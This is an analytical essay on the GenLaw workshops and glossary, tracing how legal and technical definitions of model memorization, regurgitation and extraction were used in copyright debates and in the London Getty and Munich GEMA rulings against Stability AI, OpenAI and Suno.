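The "stochastic parrot" metaphor comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who described a language model as stitching together word sequences from its training data without reference to meaning. It is a fair warning that models sometimes repeat whatever appeared most often in that data. Critics reply that the metaphor understates what models can do, and their case has grown stronger since 2023. GenLaw adds that whether a model resembles a human mind matters less for regulation than how the law should treat its inputs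 and outputs. That is sensible advice for lawyers, who can usually decide without a theory of meaning whether a text is defamatory or copied.

A language model also resembles a search engine, since both answer questions in ordinary language. But a search engine looks up entries in a database, while a model relies on what its parameters retain from training. GenLaw therefore suggests thinking of a model's outputs as a noisy version of the database, often without a source and sometimes wrong. In Washington, Bau said this difference makes takedown requests easy for a search company to honour and very hard for a model's developer. The comparison needs updating because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. These chatbots are partly search engines, and their operators can remove a page from the search results without changing the model.

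*Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation* ends with a related warning against treating any single analogy as definitive. Copyright law already has rules for search engines, libraries and authors, so a judge who accepts one of these comparisons too early has partly decided the case.

### The talks and their records

All three workshops have recordings. ICML's *Generative AI and Law (GenLaw)* (2023) has video of the Honolulu day and describes the talks as tutorials. Most lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Grimmelmann's liveblogs are quicker to use because they are searchable, but he typed them as people spoke, and they are not transcripts. He left out a panel in Washington because he was on it, and he missed a Vienna talk on machine unlearning when the livestream failed.

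The notes also contain errors. GenLaw's programme lists a talk by Nicholas Carlini on "Machine Learning & Memorization", which the liveblog records as "Monetization". In the same talk, Carlini distinguished models that always, sometimes or never emit their training data, but the notes have "never omit", which reverses the meaning. The videos are a safer source for quotations.

Samuelson's talk covers some of what the missing copyright explainer would. She illustrated substantial similarity, the test the glossary omits, with the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson*. The poster infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* picture of the world as seen from Manhattan because its overall appearance was similar, although many details differed.

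She also showed that copying can be wrong without infringing copyright. In *Ho v. Taflove*, a researcher developed a mathematical model of how electrons behave, and two others published a paper that drew on it. According to Grimmelmann, Samuelson called this academic misconduct, but Ho lost the copyright case because the model counted as an idea, not as expression.

Samuelson took a firmer position than the supply-chain article on who infringes when a user asks for an image of Snoopy. She thought the user does, because no human at the company decided to make that image. The company might still be liable indirectly if it had the right and ability to control its users and profited from the infringement. Engineers who design account controls may not realise that the power to control users is part of a legal test.

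She also explained why some of the suits involved such large sums. US law forbids removing information such as an author's name from a work to help infringement, and sets minimum damages of $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400,000 violations would come to a billion dollars.

Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, asked whether differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a computation's result, could help with copyright. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright owner generally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. A developer could avoid access by removing every copyrighted item from the training data, but it may not be obvious which items those are. Filtering out similar outputs is no easier, because nobody has a precise definition of similarity.

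Kamath therefore presented a weaker requirement, "near access-freeness", proposed by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak. It compares the real model with a safe one that never saw the work. In one version of their definition, for any prompt and any output y,

P[real model produces y] ≤ 2^k · P[safe model produces y],

where a smaller k gives stronger protection. Suppose the safe model has one chance in 10^50 of producing a certain poem by luck. If k is 20, the factor is about a million, so the real model's chance is at most about one in 10^44. Differential privacy leads to something similar, because it keeps a model close to the one that the developer would have got without any given record.

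Deciding what counts as a record is difficult. Kamath asked whether it should be a sentence, a document, an image or all of an artist's works. If a record is one image and ε is 1, the largest factor allowed for that image is e, about 2.7. For a character who appears in ten images, the limit for all ten together is e^10, about 22,000, and Snoopy appears in far more than ten. Kamath warned that the method might not protect an artist's style, which no single picture contains.

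He also said he had no idea whether near access-freeness would hold up in court. There is good reason for doubt, because the method limits what a model generates but doesn't settle whether the developer's copying of the work into the training data was lawful.

Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of GenLaw's organisers, gave a companion talk in Washington on what differential privacy can't do. It hides rare details and keeps common ones, but a detail's frequency is a poor guide to its sensitivity. In a set of hospital notes, several patients' records might mention that the scanner is broken. A model could learn this because it is repeated, even if it identifies the hospital. The model might not learn that a lumbar puncture requires local anaesthetic if only one record mentions it, though this is harmless and worth learning. Grimmelmann's notes also give her example of a message in which someone asks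 Bob whether he has heard about Alice's divorce. It is unclear whose record the message belongs to, because it concerns both people.

The Vienna talks went beyond American law, which is the glossary's main focus. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told the audience to forget about fair use in the European Union. A 2019 directive allows research organisations to copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections. Others may do so unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer models in Europe must respect those opt-outs even if they trained the models elsewhere. Whether a company needed permission to copy a website can therefore depend on a few lines in the site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may collect, and American fair use has no equivalent rule.

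## How the resources have been used, with memorization as the test case

"Memorization" is the hardest test of GenLaw's vocabulary because the parties to several copyright suits disagree about what it means, and judges have had to choose between their definitions. GenLaw's authors have also defined it in more than one way.

### The definitions of 2023

In the main text of the 2023 report, Cooper and colleagues use "memorization" and "regurgitation" roughly interchangeably to mean that a model encodes details from its training data and can therefore produce outputs that closely resemble that data. A footnote adds that some people use "regurgitation" for the output and "memorization" to mean that the model contains a perfect copy of an example, whether or not it ever outputs that copy.

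The glossary separates three words:

- A model has **memorized** a training example if someone can discover information about the example inside the model, by any means.
- A user can **extract** an example if some prompt makes the model produce an exact or almost exact copy.
- A model **regurgitates** an example when its output is very similar or almost identical to it, whether or not the user wanted that.

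The first of these is too broad. Engineers can sometimes infer from a model's behaviour that a certain document was in the training data, without recovering any of its text. That is information about the document, so on a literal reading the model has memorized it. The footnote's "perfect copy" is too narrow, since a copy with one changed comma would not count. A lawyer who relies on the main text will use "memorization" differently from one who relies on the glossary, which is the kind of confusion the report was meant to prevent.

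The technical meaning of memorization excludes artistic style, because researchers measure memorization by comparing an output with a particular training example, and a painter's style runs through many pictures. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people speak loosely of a model memorizing a style, and that researchers study stylistic similarity, but they note that it is measured differently. They also warn that the word doesn't imply intention, as it does when an actor memorizes a script. The training procedure treats the examples that a model ends up memorizing the same way as the rest.

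### "The Files are in the Computer"

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote a tighter definition for lawyers in April 2024 and revised their essay in March 2025. A model has memorized a piece of training data when it meets four conditions:

1. Someone can reconstruct the data from the model. Any method counts, including methods that nobody has yet invented, though prompting is the usual one.
2. The result is an exact or near-exact copy. When researchers typed "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion, they got a training photograph of her back, slightly shifted and grainier. That is close enough. The essay sets no numerical threshold, because the right test differs for text, pictures and music.
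3. The copy covers a substantial portion of the original. Researchers often prompt a model with fifty tokens of a text and check whether it supplies the next fifty, which is about 25 words. Even if a model had an even chance of guessing each token, it would get fifty in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts.
4. The copy is of that specific piece of data. An image generator produced pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. Anyone would recognise the character, but no such picture was in the training data, so the model was combining things it had learned.

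The essay uses "reconstruction" to mean getting the copy out of the model by any means. Regurgitation is reconstruction in which the model generates the copy as an output, and extraction is regurgitation that the user intended. A model that regurgitates text must have memorized it, but a model can also memorize text that it never regurgitates. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with Google Books, which stores whole scanned books but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search results.

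They cite GenLaw's glossary for the phrase "through any means", but they require those means to yield a near-exact copy of the example rather than information about it. Their definition is better because it excludes the trivial cases and allows for an occasional changed word.

The essay makes clear that it isn't a test for infringement. A court once held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the film's copyright, and that phrase is far below the fifty-token threshold. A model that recites the fifty US states in alphabetical order has copied nothing that copyright protects. The Darth Vader pictures might infringe even though the model didn't memorize them.

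### One passage under each definition

Suppose a user types the first two sentences of a chapter from a novel in the training data, and the chatbot continues with the next 300 words almost exactly as published. Nobody has found another prompt that produces the passage.

| Question | 2023 report, main text | 2023 glossary | Cooper and Grimmelmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model memorized the passage? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if 300 words are a substantial portion |
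| Has it regurgitated the passage? | Yes; roughly the same thing | Yes | Yes |
| Is this extraction? | No separate definition | Yes, because a prompt can produce the copy | Only if the user wanted a copy |
| Had the model memorized it before anyone typed the opening? | Yes, because it could already produce it | Yes | Yes |

The glossary is unclear on the third row because its definition of extraction leaves out the user's intent, but its closing explanation includes it. Under the later essay, a reader who pasted in the opening two sentences to get the rest for free has extracted the passage, while a student who only wanted to know who wrote them has not. In either case, the two sentences the user typed are no evidence of memorization, because the model could have copied them from the prompt.

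The GenLaw definitions all treat memorization as something inside the model, so they agree on the last row. People who count only outputs would say that no memorization had occurred until the passage appeared on the screen.

### Whether the model is a copy

American copyright law defines "copies" as objects from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, with a machine's help if necessary. A disc that holds the film *Barbie* is a copy of it, even though nobody can see the film by looking at the disc, and even if the file is compressed. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is a copy, in this legal sense, of whatever it has memorized. In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office similarly saw a strong argument that copying a model's parameters also reproduces the works the model has memorized.

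If that is right, then everyone who downloads the model may be making another copy of the novel. A court could order the developer to destroy the model, as the *New York Times* has asked in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. A filter that blocks the passage wouldn't remove the copy. If only outputs can infringe, a filter might be enough, and the developer could also argue that the user caused the copying. OpenAI has called the *Times*'s prompts misuse of its product. The essay takes no position on who should win, since a copy may still be fair use or licensed.

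In February 2026, the International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank, argued for counting only outputs. Its brief on US privacy law, *LLMs Are Not Databases*, treats memorization as an observable event in which a model reproduces training text under particular prompts. Its main reasons are that a model's parameters encode probabilities rather than records that anyone can look up, and that privacy law generally imposes liability for disclosing or misusing personal information, not for holding a statistical trace of it.

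The second reason is sound for privacy law but applies poorly to copyright, where making a copy can infringe even if nobody else sees it. ICLE also acknowledges that researchers define memorization in other ways and that it chose the definition that best fits what the law can regulate.

The brief's argument that memorization is rare also needs care. It cites a 2021 experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from the model GPT-2 and found 604 memorized passages, which the brief reports as a rate of about 0.1%. That figure is a minimum, because the researchers checked only 1,800 of the samples by hand. About one in three of those contained memorized text, but this far overstates the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked the most suspicious samples. In any case, an average reveals little about a particular book.

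Cooper and Grimmelmann locate memorization in the model mainly because the copied text has to come from somewhere. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked that a toothpick infringes the *Times*'s copyright, because anyone who measures its length precisely enough and converts the number into letters can "find" an article there. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the measuring instructions would have to contain the whole article. Similarly, when a program merely repeats its input, the text comes from the input. They asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, then a parody about a diner they had just written. It repeated both equally well, so the test didn't show what the model had memorized.

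In real extraction, the output contains text that the prompt did not. In one experiment, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever. It eventually stopped and produced a near-exact copy of a biography of the novelist Holly Black, which had nothing to do with the instruction. Even a clever prompt can't extract something that wasn't in the training data. For example, no prompt could recover a genuine photograph of Abraham Lincoln riding a seahorse from a model trained only on paintings of landmarks.

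This is a convincing account of where the information is. It is also relevant to the question of who paid for GenLaw's work. The essay thanks two members of Google DeepMind's legal department for extensive discussion, and Cooper joined Microsoft Research after finishing it, but AI companies have resisted its conclusion in court.

### Two courts in November 2025

In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), decided by the High Court in London on 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. In the passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its parameters come purely from patterns and features learned in training.

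The judge did not have to decide between two accounts of memorization, though the ruling seems to reject Cooper and Grimmelmann's view. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs before the judgment, after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. According to the law firm William Fry's commentary, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed, not because it stored Getty's pictures. The ruling therefore can't show that Stable Diffusion has memorized nothing, and the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz came from a version of that system. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed an appeal as pending in May 2026.

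A week later, a regional court in Munich, LG München I, did have to decide. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had turned off web search and asked simple questions, such as what the words of a song were.

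The parties gave the court competing definitions of memorization. GEMA said that memorization describes the state of the model, while regurgitation describes only the output. OpenAI said that researchers use "memorization" only for a model's ability to generate content identical to training content in response to certain inputs, which amounts to regurgitation. GEMA's definition resembles Cooper and Grimmelmann's. OpenAI's is closer to the one in the main text of the 2023 report, which three of its employees had signed, although that text also describes the model as encoding the data. The resemblance doesn't prove that either side took its wording from GenLaw, but it shows that the definition a lawyer took from the report could depend on which page they read.

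The judges sided with GEMA and cited "The Files are in the Computer" twice. The first citation, alongside two technical papers, supports the finding that models can contain training data that people can extract. The second supports the conclusion that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

OpenAI had tried to show that a user can provoke any output by giving its chatbot thirteen riddles, such as six times six and the surname of a German goalkeeper, whose answers combined into lines from two of the songs. The court, LG München I, thought this helped GEMA because these heavily steered prompts were very different from GEMA's simple ones. The exchange resembles the toothpick argument, since the riddles already contained the answer.

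The court cited the essay but did not adopt its definition. It described memorization as a complete carry-over of the training data into the parameters, which is stricter than the essay's "near-exact". But it applied a looser test to the chatbot's altered versions of the lyrics, asking only whether the lyrics were clearly recognisable. The judges held that storage in the parameters is a reproduction under German law, just as an MP3 file reproduces a song despite discarding some of the sound. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs.

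In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Jakub Wyczik criticises the ruling as an example of miscommunication between law and technology, and thinks it stretches "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court in September 2026.

### The Suno ruling

The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno. It ordered Suno to stop reproducing five songs and the chorus of a sixth in Germany by storing them in a model's parameters (LG München I, 2026).

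The evidence in this case is harder to classify. GEMA's side typed in each song's original lyrics and title, along with a musical style, so only the music in the output could be evidence of memorization. It also entered the same prompt many times, 176 times for the hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and chose the output that showed the infringement most strikingly.

Evidence from repeated attempts still has some value. If a model reproduces a tune in only one attempt in a hundred, the chance that it will do so at least once in 176 attempts is 1 − 0.99^176, or about 83%. Even that one-in-a-hundred rate is far higher than luck would explain for a long melody. But searching 176 outputs for the closest match also makes it more likely that someone will find a vague resemblance, so the second condition, a near-exact copy, becomes more important. The court's order describes the outputs as reworkings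 of the songs, which may not meet that condition.

The parties argued about vocabulary again. GEMA objected that Suno's expression "memorization effects" does not exist in the research.

### Who has used the glossary and the articles

The first Munich judgment is the best evidence that people outside GenLaw have used its work for something important. The judges cited the essay, not the glossary, and they had it because GEMA had filed it as an exhibit. They also cited Carlini's 2021 paper, which predates GenLaw by two years, though its authors include Katherine Lee and two others who later signed the 2023 report.

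The glossary's influence is easiest to trace inside the group. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite it twice in their essay, but they led the work on it, so the citations show continuity in their own work more than adoption by others.

Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, signed the 2023 report but has not kept to the shared definitions. In *Persistence of memorization*, a post about the two November rulings on his blog TechnoLlama, he defines memorization as storing and reproducing particular examples *rather than* learning general patterns, whereas in the essay a model can do both.

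Guadamuz prefers the London judge's approach and hopes the Munich court's treatment of memorization will be seen as an outlier. He argues that authors have an exclusive right over reproduction, not memorization, and that "the proof is in the output". He adds that a later study by Cooper and others found memorization of books to be extremely rare, except for outliers in one model, including *Harry Potter* and *1984*.

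Guadamuz disagrees with the essay less than he seems to. He would let a copyright claim proceed if the owner could prove that a model can reproduce a specific work. Cooper and Grimmelmann also rely on outputs as evidence, because nobody can read a novel directly from a model's parameters. He and they disagree about whether the output is the copying itself or proof of an earlier copy. An agreed definition could have made that clear from the start.

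Citations are also a poor measure of a glossary, since people who look up a word seldom cite where they found it. Course syllabuses and library guides would be better evidence for a resource aimed at beginners, though a listing shows only that a teacher or librarian thought it worth recommending. To test whether the glossary helps readers understand more, a researcher could give lawyers a technical passage containing "pre-training" and "memorization", let half of them use the glossary, and then ask all of them what the developer in the passage had done.
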